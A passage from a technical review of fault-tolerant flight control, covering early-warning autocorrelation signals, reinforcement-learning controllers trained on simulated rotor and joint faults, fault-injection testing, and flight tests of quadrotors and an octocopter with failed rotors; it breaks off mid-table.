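At d = 2 the controller still balanced the pole as accurately as at d = 0.5, but the autocorrelation had already risen. No single level of autocorrelation signals danger in every case. A second experiment used a lighter cart, which required the controller to react faster than it could. The pole fell in 1% of those runs at an autocorrelation of 0.79, whereas in the first experiment it never fell at 0.83.

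For the flight tests, van Beers and colleagues cut pieces off one propeller of a small quadrotor, which reduced that rotor's thrust by about 14.5% and then 21.5%. At each level the drone made five hovering flights and five flights in a figure of eight. With the larger loss it could hover, but three of the five figure-of-eight flights ended in a crash and the other two included uncontrolled climbs. The autocorrelation in hover was clearly higher than normal at this level, so a hover test would have given a warning before the figure of eight. With the 14.5% loss, the autocorrelation in hover was no different from that of a healthy drone and increased only in the figure of eight.

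*Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 247 flights of about a minute each, with 0%, 10% or 15% of one propeller's blade tips missing. It compared the typical autocorrelation of each rotor. A value from a damaged drone was higher than one from a healthy drone 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% of the time at 15%, where chance would give 50%. These differences are statistically reliable over many flights, but a single one-minute flight at 10% damage would provide very little evidence of damage. The method needs a healthy reference, and it doesn't show what caused the problem or how close the drone is to instability.

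A third study, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), used the indicator to forecast loss of control. It analysed recordings in which undamaged quadrotors spun so fast that motor delays made the controller unstable. On one drone, the forecaster predicted all 34 losses of control and raised false alarms on two of 11 normal flights. On another, it predicted 48 of 49, on average 0.44 seconds ahead. The longest warning in the study was about 0.9 seconds. With nearly the same settings, the forecaster also detected all eight uncontrolled climbs on two other drones. The analysis used recorded data, so no controller has yet acted on such a warning to save a drone.

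Critical slowing down can only precede a loss of stability that develops gradually or in steps. If a propeller flies off, there is no period of slower recovery to measure, and van Beers and colleagues explicitly exclude such sudden failures. The indicator could give a reason to ground a drone with a chipped blade before its next flight, but if a rotor stops in the air, a residual still has to reveal it within a fraction of a second.

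## Learned controllers tested on simulated failures

A designed fault-tolerant controller contains an explicit description of each fault, such as the fraction of thrust that a motor has lost, and a rule for responding to it. A learned controller needs neither because it acquires its behaviour through training. This training usually takes place in simulation, where crashes damage no hardware. Most of the evidence that learned controllers tolerate faults also comes from simulation.

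### Practising with broken vehicles

Learned controllers are usually trained by reinforcement learning. A neural network, called the policy, receives the vehicle's state and outputs a command many times a second. A formula, called the reward, scores the result of each command, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make commands that lead to high total scores more likely.

In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to keep a simulated 27-gram quadrotor hovering at a target. At every step, the drone loses half a point per metre from the target. It also loses points for tilting, moving fast and changing commands abruptly. It gains 0.05 points within 0.52 metres of the target, or 0.1 points within 0.173 metres, or a full point once it has stayed that close for a second. A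 level, motionless drone therefore scores about −0.5 at 1 metre, −0.1 at 0.3 metres and +0.05 at 0.1 metres, rising to 0.95 after a second there.

The policy learns to tolerate faults by training on faulty vehicles, not through any term in this formula. Kim and colleagues cut the speed of one motor by 10 to 20%. Thrust is proportional to the square of the speed, so the rotor lost 19 to 36% of its thrust. They also randomly varied the drone's physical properties by up to 20%, a technique known as domain randomisation.

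A policy trained only in this way is a form of passive fault-tolerant control, since one fixed response has to suit every training vehicle. It also has the usual drawback of passive control. In *MAVEN*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained policies to race drones of different masses through waypoints. On a track with a sharp switchback, a policy trained only on a 260-gram drone finished in 1.54 seconds with that drone. A policy trained on random masses from 250 to 500 grams took 2.63 seconds with the same drone, because it flew as cautiously as the heavier drones required.

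### Inferring the fault from recent motion

To avoid this compromise, both groups add an adaptation module that infers the vehicle's current dynamics from its recent motion. For example, if a drone keeps dipping towards one corner despite commands that should hold it level, the rotor at that corner is probably weak.

Kim and colleagues train their system in two phases. In the first, a small network compresses the simulated vehicle's true physical parameters, which are hard to measure on a real drone, into eight numbers. The policy learns to use these numbers along with the drone's state. In the second phase, the policy stays fixed, and an adaptation module learns to reproduce the eight numbers from the last second of states and commands. In use, the module replaces the small network, with no further training. The module is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The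 policy only assists an ordinary PID controller (one that responds to the present error, its running total and its rate of change) and can add at most 20% to that controller's command.

The module in *MAVEN* learns without such a teacher. It takes a sample of recent steps, each recording what the drone observed, what it did and what happened next. It makes a rough guess at six numbers from each step and combines the guesses into a more precise one. Training adjusts the module so that these numbers help predict the drone's next position and reward.

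An adaptation module serves the same purpose as diagnosis in active fault-tolerant control, but the six numbers it outputs have no assigned meaning. An operator cannot tell from them that the left rear rotor is at half strength, and a designer cannot easily set a threshold at which the drone should land.

Kim and colleagues compared their transformer with the PID controller alone and with an earlier adaptation method that came from work on walking robots and uses a simpler network. The table gives the success rate in 100 tests and the typical position error.

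| Simulated drone | Transformer adaptation | Earlier adaptation method | PID alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 g, used in training | 95%, 0.129 m | 86%, 0.153 m | 53%, 1.220 m |
| 40.5 g, new | 91%, 0.165 m | 85%, 0.182 m | 55%, 1.340 m |
| 18.9 g, new | 96%, 0.109 m | 87%, 0.136 m | 45%, 1.286 m |

Chance could explain the six-point difference on the heavy drone. Over all three drones, though, the transformer succeeded in 282 of 300 tests and the earlier method in 258, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Success means staying within 0.173 metres of the target for one second, so a drone that crashed afterwards could still count as a success.

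Kim and colleagues conclude that their method remains stable beyond its training distribution. This holds only for the vehicles, whose masses differ from the training drone's by 50% and 30%, because the tests used the same range of faults as the training.

### Just outside the training range

Zhou and colleagues tested a fault more severe than any in training. They trained their policy with one of the four rotors missing 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of its maximum thrust. About 82,000 simulated drones flew in parallel and accumulated more than two years of flight in 53 minutes. The policy then flew 100 random five-waypoint tracks at each level of thrust loss.

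| Training | 30% loss | 45% loss | 60% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 69% | 11% | 0% |
| Random faults | over 96% | over 96% | 31% |
| Random faults and adaptation | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | over 70% |

Adaptation clearly helps after a 60% loss of thrust. Whether this shows generalisation depends on how different a 60% loss is from a 50% loss, and the two seem fairly similar. The drone's rotors can together lift 3.5 times its weight, so in hover each works at about 29% of its maximum. A rotor can still produce 1.75 times its share of the weight after a 50% loss, 1.4 times after a 60% loss, and about 1.05 times after a 70% loss, the most that Zhou and colleagues tried in real flights.

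The drone can hover normally unless the loss exceeds about 71%. Above that, it has to give up control of its heading and spin, as Mueller and D'Andrea's quadrotor does. At 60%, the control problem is therefore the same as in training, but with less room for error.

The fall from nearly 100% to just over 70% is also hard to interpret. Some tracks may be too demanding for any controller with such a weak rotor, or the network may control the drone poorly in unfamiliar conditions. Testing a specialist policy trained at 60% on the same tracks could separate these explanations. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for mass instead. With a 550-gram drone, 10% heavier than any in training, their adaptive policy finished the switchback in 2.13 seconds, compared with 2.12 for a specialist trained at that mass and 3.07 for the policy trained on random masses without adaptation. The adaptive policy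 again came close to the specialists on two longer tracks of more than 20 waypoints each. This is better evidence of generalisation than the 60% result, though an extra 10% of mass is also only a small step outside the training range.

Success just outside the range therefore shows that the policy's response changes sensibly as a familiar fault gets worse. It provides little evidence of how the policy would handle a motor stuck at full output, two weak rotors or a frozen gyroscope. *FT-WBC* (2026), a study of four-legged robots with an arm, similarly objects that earlier work on walking robots relied on training with predefined faults, which does not fully prepare a robot for other failures.

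### Putting an explicit fault estimate back in

Some researchers combine learning with an explicit estimate of the fault. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) trained a network to estimate each joint's remaining strength, from 0 (dead) to 1 (healthy), using the robot's last ten observations and actions. The policy receives these estimates and can shift work to the stronger joints. They simulated 14,716 combinations of weakened joints across all their robots and tasks.

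| Task | Trained without faults | Random faults | Random faults and joint estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 (four legs), flat ground, total reward | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie (two legs), flat ground, total reward | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Robot arm stacking cubes, success rate | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

The policies in the last two columns had the same faults, network size and training budget, so most of the improvement on these tasks came from the estimates. In *MAVEN*, by contrast, random faults alone were enough for losses of up to 45%, probably because one cautious style of flying can suit 20 fairly mild faults in a single rotor. The walking robots had up to eight of their twelve joints weakened or dead, and no single gait is likely to suit all these combinations. Knowing which joint is weak also matters, since a policy given one overall health figure instead of one for each joint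 reached only 82% of the full method's performance.

The biggest gain that Zhang and colleagues report is 928%, for Cassie with six to eight weakened joints, but this percentage overstates the improvement because the baseline's reward was only 3.94. In about 16% of Cassie's fault conditions, the new policy did no better than the one trained without faults.

An explicit estimate can also be wrong. Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, simulated a spacecraft that turns by speeding up or slowing down four reaction wheels. They calculated the ideal correction for many sampled faults and trained a network to imitate it. In use, one layer keeps adjusting to reduce the tracking error. They chose this layer by randomly disturbing each layer's weights and measuring the effect on the error.

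Taheri and colleagues then gave the designed part of their controller an estimate of the fault. Tracking improved when one wheel lost 50% of its torque and the estimate was 40%. It became worse when another wheel lost 75% and the estimate was 45%, so a sufficiently poor diagnosis can do more harm than none. For a single wheel, the controller would correct for a 45% loss by commanding about 1.8 times the intended torque, but after a 75% loss the wheel would deliver only 45% of the intended torque.

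In *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, an observer that is designed rather than learned handles all the faults. It estimates actuator and sensor faults, then subtracts the estimates from the command and the measurement respectively. The learned controller was trained only on yaw and without faults, but it also worked for roll and pitch. In simulation, the observer and controller together kept the UAV on its path through four simultaneous actuator faults, four successive ones, and two actuator faults followed by two sensor faults. The results are plots of single runs, so they give no success rate.

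The sensor-fault result is puzzling because the paper's mathematical condition for telling faults apart appears to fail here. In the observer's linear model, nothing depends on the drone's absolute height, so an altimeter that reads a metre too high gives the same measurements as a healthy altimeter on a drone that is a metre higher.

### A rotor that stops completely

Kim and colleagues did not study complete failures. Habib, Maqsood and ud Din (2025), in *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a quadrotor that loses one propeller at a height of 100 metres. They tried dynamic programming and a neural network trained for more than 130,000 episodes. Dynamic programming evaluates the possible commands at every step and keeps the best, which takes a lot of computing.

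With a single reward, the drone kept spinning faster and could not hold its height, so Habib and colleagues switched between two. One rewards the controller for holding height when the drone spins below 10 radians per second, and the other rewards it for slowing the spin above that rate. The dynamic-programming controller learned to cut the two rotors that provide most of the lift and run the rotor opposite the failed one at full speed for five or six steps. This slows the spin while the drone sinks a little, and the drone then climbs back.

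The neural network kept the drone up for a full episode, about 170 seconds. The dynamic programming controller kept it up for 50 minutes according to the paper's results, but 10 minutes according to its conclusion. Both controllers also recovered from initial disturbances such as a sideways speed of 5 metres per second or a tilt of 20 degrees.

These results are probably better evidence about the simulator than about a real drone. Habib and colleagues omitted air drag on the drone's body from their model. On Mueller and D'Andrea's quadrotor, drag limits the spin to a steady rate, so the learned manoeuvre partly solves a problem that the simulation created. The manoeuvre also needs rotors that change speed instantly, which real motors cannot do. The controller also doesn't have to find the fault, because Habib and colleagues built the model around one particular dead rotor.

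### Policies that lose their sensors

Policies that assume a good position and orientation estimate, such as those of Kim and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, rely on other software to handle sensor faults. *MEMBOT* (2025), a study of robots with intermittent sensors, notes that few researchers have focused on sensor dropout. Most assume complete but noisy readings or leave out persistent losses.

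This omission can make a policy look more robust than it is. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) tested a robot-arm policy by withholding each observation with a fixed probability, and the policy remained robust as this probability rose from 0.35 to 0.70. If each loss is independent, even a probability of 0.70 gives gaps that average 3.3 control cycles, and only about one gap in a thousand lasts 20 cycles or more, whereas a camera with a broken cable stays off. During a gap, the arm also continues movements it has already planned, while the simpler policies in the comparison hold still until the next observation. A drone without a position estimate cannot safely continue a planned movement or hold still for long.

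*Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that even robot policies designed for robustness recover only to a limited extent when a camera fails completely, and that earlier methods for handling missing sensors need retraining for each new pattern of loss.

Memory seems to help learned controllers cope with sensor faults. *MEMBOT* cites work in which policies with memory did better than both memoryless policies and classical filters when sensors worked only intermittently. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a policy with memory to get a fallen quadrotor off the ground and into a stable hover, although its sensor readings were sometimes invalid. The policy needed no separate state estimator and also worked on a real drone.

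### Fault-injection campaigns

Fault injection is the deliberate introduction of faults into a running system. A fault injection campaign needs a list of faults, a place to insert them, a rule for when they start and stop, and a measure of how well the vehicle performs under them. The vehicle can be simulated entirely in software, or a real autopilot board can fly a simulated aircraft, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing.

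Cooper and Ravela (2023), in *A Stochastic Compound Failure Model for Testing Resilience of Autonomous Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, argue from their experience with cheap research aircraft that real faults often come and go and accumulate, whereas many studies inject one fault and leave it in place. They model faults as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. Each state specifies which of five actuators are stuck: the two ailerons, the elevator, the rudder and the throttle. Once a second, a faulty aircraft has a 30% chance of staying in the same state, a 40% chance of returning to full health and a 30% chance, shared among the permitted further failures, of developing another fault, so an episode of faults lasts 2.5 seconds on average. At one point the paper gives the chance of a further failure as 60%, which would bring the total to 130%.

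Cooper and Ravela flew simulated aircraft along a folded path with increasingly tight turns. They scored each flight by its distance from the planned path after allowing for differences in timing, so lower scores are better. They compared the PX4 autopilot's standard PID controller with an adaptive controller that retunes its gains in flight, at two settings of a mixing weight.

| Controller | Flights with faults | Mean score without faults | Mean score with faults | Standard deviation with faults |
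|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 8 | 461 | 595 | 154 |
| Adaptive, weight 0.5 | 11 | 604 | 1,196 | 302 |
| Adaptive, weight 1 | 12 | 457 | 610 | 163 |

The adaptive controller with a weight of 0.5 was clearly worse. The other two scored too closely to tell apart, because scores varied by over 150 from flight to flight. Reliably detecting a 10% difference between them would take roughly 110 flights each.

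Cooper and Ravela suggest that the adaptive controller tunes itself tightly to one condition and then performs poorly when the condition changes. Learned adaptation modules may have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues' transformer uses the last second of motion, so for much of a 2.5-second fault its data would still include healthy flight. They did not test faults that come and go, and Zhang and colleagues leave changing faults to future work.

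The choice of faults also limits what such a campaign can show. Cooper and Ravela excluded combinations that they considered unrecoverable or too dangerous for later field tests, such as a stuck elevator together with a stuck throttle. Their software simulates a stuck actuator by sending it a zero command, which for a control surface normally means the neutral position, a much milder fault than a rudder jammed hard over. The first version of their injection software also overloaded the weaker of the autopilot's two processors and crashed it.

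A simulator can replay the same faults for every controller, which makes comparisons fairer. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark for robot-arm policies, includes 300 cases of sudden camera corruption, each run once with clean images and once with noise and blocked patches. Both runs use the same actions until the corruption starts, so earlier differences cannot explain the result. All 300 cases count towards the score, even if the robot never reaches the point where the corruption should begin.

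Simulated tests are also easy to repeat, though researchers do not always run many of them. If a policy completes 100 tracks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Zhou and colleagues simulated more than twice that many drones at the same time during training.

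### What the simulator leaves out

More simulation runs do not help with a fault that the simulation omits. Kim et al., Zhou et al. and Zhang et al. all represent an actuator fault by scaling down the actuator's response or its limit. A real propeller with a broken tip also vibrates and can shake the gyroscope, which adds a sensor fault to the actuator fault. Simulations also often omit delays. A drone flying at 7 metres per second travels 35 centimetres during an extra delay of 50 milliseconds, and a policy trained without that delay may correct too late.

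One underwater study allows a direct comparison between simulation and reality. Hamamatsu, Remmas and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots*, trained a controller to bring a four-finned, turtle-shaped robot to the surface with up to three fins stuck. The controller has a memory but receives no information about which fins have failed. Training ended once the robot had surfaced in 99 of its last 100 simulated attempts.

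In a real pool, the robot surfaced in 24 of 28 attempts with the learned controller and 8 of 14 with an ordinary PID controller. Hamamatsu and colleagues tested the learned controller twice on each of the 14 possible combinations of stuck fins. The same two combinations, each with only one working fin, failed both times, which suggests a systematic error. The learned controller handled every case with one or two stuck fins but only two of the four cases with three, while the PID controller handled three of those four. The simulator treats the robot's soft fins as rigid, and this error may matter more when the robot relies on a single fin.

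## Flight tests with failed parts

Flight tests take time and may destroy the aircraft, so researchers report far fewer flights than simulated runs. How much a flight proves depends largely on whether the part failed in the air or was already missing at take-off, and on whether the experimenters gave the controller information about the failure.

### Neural networks on the F-15 and X-36

In December 1998, the X-36, a remotely piloted tailless jet that NASA and Boeing had developed, made two flights with a neural network meant to compensate for damaged or malfunctioning control surfaces. The flights supported the approach but were too few to show how often it would work.

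*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the history of a much longer programme that NASA and Boeing ran on a modified F-15B fighter. In the first phase, a neural network estimated how the forces on the aircraft changed with its motion and its control surfaces. By 2003 it could update these estimates in flight, but the flight controls did not make full use of them, so the complete adaptive loop ran only in simulation.

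In the second phase, flown from 2006 to 2008, the network corrected the controller's commands directly and kept learning during flight. Because a pilot was aboard, the engineers simulated the damage in software. They compared flights with and without the network, using pilots' ratings and measured performance. The network improved pitch control under simulated structural damage. With control-surface faults, the results ranged from slightly better pitch control to occasional pilot-induced roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response keep reinforcing each other.

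Emami and colleagues describe how such adaptive controllers can go wrong. A network that learns quickly acts like a controller with very high gain, so it can drive the actuators to their limits or excite motions that the model leaves out. Its correction may also be added to the output of a controller designed for the healthy aircraft, and after a severe fault the combined command can be too strong. The F-15 engineers changed the network's inputs, gradually reduced its weights and stopped it from learning in certain ranges. These changes helped considerably, but the programme had also revealed unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. In 2009 NASA began a follow-on project to develop more intuitive adaptive controllers and verify them thoroughly.

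### Three rotors, in a wind tunnel and by camera

Mueller and D'Andrea showed that a quadrotor can hover without one of its rotors if the whole vehicle is allowed to spin. They tested this in a laboratory where external cameras tracked the drone. Researchers later flew quadrotors in this condition with fewer and fewer of the laboratory's advantages.

In *High-Speed Flight of Quadrotor Despite Loss of Single Rotor* (2018), Sun, Sijbers and colleagues removed one rotor from a quadrotor and flew it freely in a large wind tunnel at more than 9 metres per second. Digital Trends identified the drone as an off-the-shelf Parrot Bebop 2 and put this speed at roughly half its normal maximum. A hover model does not describe the aerodynamic forces on a spinning drone at such speeds, so the controller relied more on sensor measurements and less on the model. In *Incremental Nonlinear Fault-Tolerant Control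 of a Quadrotor*, Sun, Wang and colleagues did the same with two opposite rotors missing, at more than 8 metres per second. Both controllers had the failure information from the start.

Outdoors, a drone has to work out its own orientation, and spinning makes this harder. Software normally finds "down" from the accelerometer, which measures gravity when the drone hovers quietly. If the drone spins at 1,200 degrees per second and the accelerometer sits one centimetre from the spin axis, it also registers a sideways acceleration of 4.4 metres per second squared. That is nearly half of gravity, and the software would estimate that a level drone was leaning by 24 degrees.

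In *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights* (2020), Narasimhan, de Visser and colleagues measured this offset by balancing an Intel Shooting Star quadrotor on a table and spinning it by hand, so that the software could subtract it. They then flew the drone with only three propellers in a living room, in an office and outdoors, where a pilot steered it around a table. It used only its own sensors, including satellite navigation outdoors, and stayed stable while spinning at about 1,200 degrees per second. Because the propeller was missing from take-off, these flights did not test the moment of failure. They also noted that the only commercial autopilot that seemed to handle a lost rotor was DJI's, which could land the Matrice 300 RTK on three propellers.

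In *Autonomous Quadrotor Flight despite Rotor Failure with Onboard Vision Sensors*, Sun, Cioffi and colleagues (2021) also flew a quadrotor without satellite positioning. It located itself with a downward-facing camera, a range sensor and an inertial measurement unit. After it took off on four rotors, the experimenters switched one off in flight and signalled the failure to the controller. The drone then spun at over 20 radians per second but could still follow nine target points around a square. Outdoors, it flew four metres forward and back.

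The spin blurs the camera's images. At 20 radians per second, the drone turns 2.3 degrees during a 2-millisecond exposure and nearly 14 degrees during the 12-millisecond exposure needed in dim light. The team therefore also tried an event camera, in which each pixel records changes in brightness as they happen rather than as part of a complete frame. They compared the typical position error with each camera while the damaged drone tried to hold still.

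| Light at the test site | Exposure of standard camera | Standard camera | Event camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 lux (bright office) | 2 ms | 0.50 m | 0.48 m |
| 100 lux | 8 ms | 0.93 m | 0.42 m |
| 50 lux | 12 ms | Crash | 0.58 m |
| 10 lux | 12 ms | Crash | 0.89 m |
| 1 lux | 12 ms | Crash | Failed |

The ordinary camera is good enough in daylight, and an event camera lets the method also work at dusk or in a dim warehouse. But the software treats every point it tracks as lying on flat ground, so stairs or rubble under the drone would add errors that these tests did not measure.

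### Treating a dead rotor as a gust

All of these controllers require information about which rotor has failed. Ke, Cai and Quan (2022) removed this requirement in *Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter*. Their controller compares the thrust and torque that the software commanded with those implied by the drone's motion, and treats the difference as a disturbance, as if a gust had caused it. It then uses a smoothed estimate of the disturbance to calculate the next command.

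Suppose the drone needs a torque of 1 unit, but with one rotor dead it produces only a quarter of what the software commands. The first command of 1 produces 0.25, so the software estimates a disturbance of 0.75 and adds it to the required torque, making the next command 1.75. This produces 0.44, and the command after that is 2.31. The commands approach 4, which would produce the full unit. The quarter matches Ke and colleagues' model, in which losing one rotor cuts the response to a quarter for one combination of thrust and torque and leaves the other combinations at full strength.

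With two or three rotors dead, some combinations do not respond, so the commands in the example would keep growing without any effect. Ke and colleagues added a feedback term that limits the commands by leaving part of the disturbance uncorrected. The term also makes a drone with one dead rotor lean toward that rotor and use all three of the others, which gives it more control than flying on two.

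The controller gives up a damaged drone's heading without switching modes. When the rotors cannot produce all the thrust and torque that the software commands, the software selects the rotor thrusts with the smallest weighted error. Errors in the tilting torques have a weight of 20, errors in total thrust a weight of 1, and errors in the turning torque a weight of 0.01. A healthy drone holds its heading because its rotors can meet all the commands.

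Ke and colleagues tested the method outdoors on a 0.72-kilogram quadrotor with satellite navigation and a standard autopilot board. They flew it eight times, once hovering and once under position control in each of four cases: with one rotor stopped, two neighbouring rotors stopped, two opposite rotors stopped, and three rotors stopped. The drone stayed controllable in all eight flights with the same controller and settings. It could fly on one rotor because each rotor can lift 8.5 newtons and the drone weighs 7.1. Mueller and D'Andrea's drone had no rotor strong enough for this.

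The spin reached about 42 radians per second (2,400 degrees per second) in the worst cases. The gyroscope can measure only 2,000 degrees per second about one axis, so the team mounted the autopilot board at an angle of 43 degrees to spread the rotation over two axes.

After one rotor stopped, the drone overshot its position by up to 10 metres, which would be too far between buildings. The drone must already be spinning when it loses a second or third rotor, so the method suits rotors that fail one after another. The controller cannot stabilise the drone in two of the cases where neighbouring rotors fail, because its corrections then slow the spin that keeps the drone upright.

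### Finding the failure and flying on through a forest

*Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, by a team from Nanjing University, Zhejiang University and elsewhere, uses the active approach. After diagnosing the failure, the drone also plans a route around unmapped obstacles.

The fault detection system has separate detectors for motors and propellers. The motor detector compares each motor's measured speed with the commanded speed and raises an alarm when the ratio falls to 0.2 or less. This check would miss a lost propeller, because the motor still turns at the commanded speed. The propeller detector therefore calculates the thrust and torque that the measured motor speeds should produce, compares them with the drone's actual motion, and attributes the shortfall to individual rotors. It raises an alarm when a rotor's missing thrust exceeds 80% of its maximum.

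That threshold probably makes the propeller detector slower. A rotor in hover normally produces much less than its maximum thrust, so losing its propeller cannot at first remove 80% of that maximum. The alarm seems to come only after the controller has sped up the bare motor to try to compensate. During take-off there is no time for this, so a third check looks for sudden sideways or angular acceleration instead.

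The controller uses model predictive control. It predicts the drone's motion over the next second in 20 steps, and chooses the rotor thrusts that keep that motion closest to the plan. It repeats this calculation 200 times a second. When a detector raises an alarm, the software sets the failed rotor's maximum thrust to zero and the controller continues with the other three. Each calculation took 1.9 milliseconds on average and 3.2 at most on a powerful onboard computer, within the 5 milliseconds available. The team expects that a smaller computer, such as a Raspberry Pi, would have difficulty running it.

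After a failure, the route planner also lowers its limit on acceleration. It assumes, cautiously, that the rotor opposite the failed one contributes nothing either, which leaves two rotors. The new limit is

a = γ × (√((2T)² − (mg)²) − f) ÷ m

where T is the greatest thrust of one rotor, mg the drone's weight, f the greatest air drag and γ a safety factor no larger than 1. The square root is the sideways force left over once the drone has supported its own weight. If each rotor on the team's 1.15-kilogram drone could lift 10 newtons, two rotors would allow a sideways acceleration of about 14 metres per second squared before drag and the safety factor. Four would allow 33. Without this change, the planner could choose turns that the damaged drone cannot make.

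The remaining changes are to the hardware. Four plates on the landing gear, each 35 by 77 millimetres, add drag that slows the drone's spin. After a failure, the drone spun at about 11 radians per second, roughly half the rate in Sun and colleagues' camera flights, although the two drones also differ in other ways. The drone with plates carries a lidar instead of a camera. The lidar uses laser light to measure distances in every horizontal direction, so its coverage barely depends on which way the drone faces, and it works in the dark.

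The team compared its detection and recovery with those of a competing active method in simulation. That method's code was not public, so the team combined the published detector with its own predictive controller. Each group had 20 simulated flights.

| Simulated failure | Detection time, new method | Detection time, rival | Success, new method | Success, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller lost in hover | 0.105 s | 0.216 s | 100% | 100% |
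| Motor stopped in hover | 0.032 s | 0.207 s | 100% | 100% |
| Propeller lost on a figure of eight at 2 m/s | 0.184 s | 0.253 s | 90% | 60% |
| Motor stopped on a figure of eight at 2 m/s | 0.028 s | 0.225 s | 100% | 70% |

Neither method missed a failure or raised a false alarm, so the other method's losses presumably came from acting too late. With 20 flights in each group, the difference with a stopped motor (100% against 70%) is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance is harder to rule out for the lost propeller.

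In the most realistic flight test, an operator struck a propeller of the hovering drone with a wooden stick, which jammed the motor. The software detected this within 27 milliseconds. The drone dropped from 1 metre to 0.45 metres, then climbed back. In two more flights, software stopped a motor while the drone followed a figure of eight at 1 metre per second, and the drone strayed from the path by at most 0.34 metres. The drone also flew this path with a propeller detached. A lost propeller takes longer to detect, but the paper gives detection times for this fault only from simulation.

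The drone again flew with one propeller removed in the indoor navigation tests. It passed through six waypoints in 66.7 seconds while a person moved obstacles into its path, and it also flew through a cluttered room in the dark. In a forest plot of about 30 by 20 metres, it flew between trees at 0.8 metres per second, through gaps less than a metre wide, while wind moved the branches. Its typical tracking error in the forest was 9 centimetres. These flights show that a damaged quadrotor can do useful work without a map or external positioning. They provide less evidence about whether it would survive losing a propeller while flying through the forest, and the team lists strong wind and the loss of a second rotor as unsolved problems.

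### Learning the air but not the failure

In *Learning-based Minimally-Sensed Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Flight Control*, O'Connell, Cho and colleagues (2023) flew a larger aircraft, a 9.4-kilogram octocopter whose farthest motors were 1.57 metres apart. A script stopped one motor while the aircraft flew at 7.5 metres per second. The controller received no warning and no measurements of motor speed.

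The software has to infer the failure from the aircraft's motion alone. It compares the forces and torques on the aircraft with those that eight healthy motors would produce, and looks for motor strengths between 0 and 1 that explain the difference. Many combinations of slightly weak motors could fit, so the calculation adds a penalty for each motor's departure from full strength, which favours explanations with few faulty motors. It then rounds low strengths down to 0 and high ones up to 1, because a real motor seldom keeps running at a small fraction of its strength. The software continues to send commands to the dead motor after finding it, so that the failure stays visible in the data.

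This worked in hover but failed in forward flight, where the air also pushes on the aircraft and the software misidentified those forces as weak motors. A neural network solves this by predicting the air forces. The team trained it on ten minutes of manual flight without motor failures, and the software keeps adjusting its output during flight. The learned part of this controller was therefore never trained on a broken vehicle, unlike the policies trained in simulation. A hand-designed estimator finds the fault, and an optimisation then redistributes the work among the other motors.

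The redistribution settled after 0.66 seconds, and the average position error was 48% lower than with the ordinary autopilot. With the network but without the fault estimator, the position error was 74% larger than with the ordinary autopilot. O'Connell and colleagues also flew a version that received the failure information directly. The table gives the average peak errors over four failures of an outer motor.

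| Controller | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autopilot | 8.4° | 8.1° | 12.9° |
| Network alone | 9.9° | 9.5° | 15.7° |
| Network and fault estimator | 7.5° | 7.4° | 7.0° |
| Told of the failure | 3.6° | 3.4° | 1.9° |

Even the ordinary autopilot kept the octocopter in the air, so these figures measure how precisely it flew, not whether it survived. Each failure also lasted only five seconds before the script restarted the motor. According to Caltech's *Virtual Sensors Help Aerial Vehicles Stay Aloft When Rotors Fail*, the group has tested a similar method on ground vehicles and plans to try this one on boats.

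Fully learned policies have flown on real drones with a weakened rotor too, in the *MAVEN* tests, though not with a dead one.

There is less evidence of this kind for fixed-wing aircraft. In *Experimental Flight Testing of a Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Autopilot for Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, Lee, Spencer and colleagues (2022) added an adaptive controller to the PX4 autopilot of a small model aeroplane. The controller uses recent flight data to adjust its own gains and needs no model of the aircraft. In real flights, the team halved the autopilot's fixed gains, which made the aeroplane follow its circular path much less accurately. The adaptive controller restored the normal accuracy. It could also learn usable gains with the fixed ones set to zero, although a pilot handled take-off and landing.

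The aeroplane itself had no faults in these flights. Its control surfaces could still move through their full range, and the adaptive controller only had to command enough movement. A jammed surface is harder to handle because it keeps pushing the aircraft to one side. Lee and colleagues tested an aileron stuck at an unknown angle only in simulation, where the adaptive controller improved path-following.

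### Is it worth finding the fault?

The octocopter tests give the clearest comparison of passive and active control because the same aircraft flew with the same failures under both. Its heading swung by 12.9 degrees on average without diagnosis, 7.0 degrees when it diagnosed the failures itself, and 1.9 degrees when it received correct information immediately. Diagnosis helps, but the delay in reaching it removes much of the possible benefit.

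A quadrotor has much less time, which makes the choice harder. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* compares its method in simulation with Ke and colleagues' passive method when a rotor fails during take-off, and records how far each drone sank below its starting height.

| Method | Detection time | Propeller lost | Motor stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | None needed | 0.26 m | 0.23 m |
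| Active, slow detection | 0.19 s | 9.3 m | 8.6 m |
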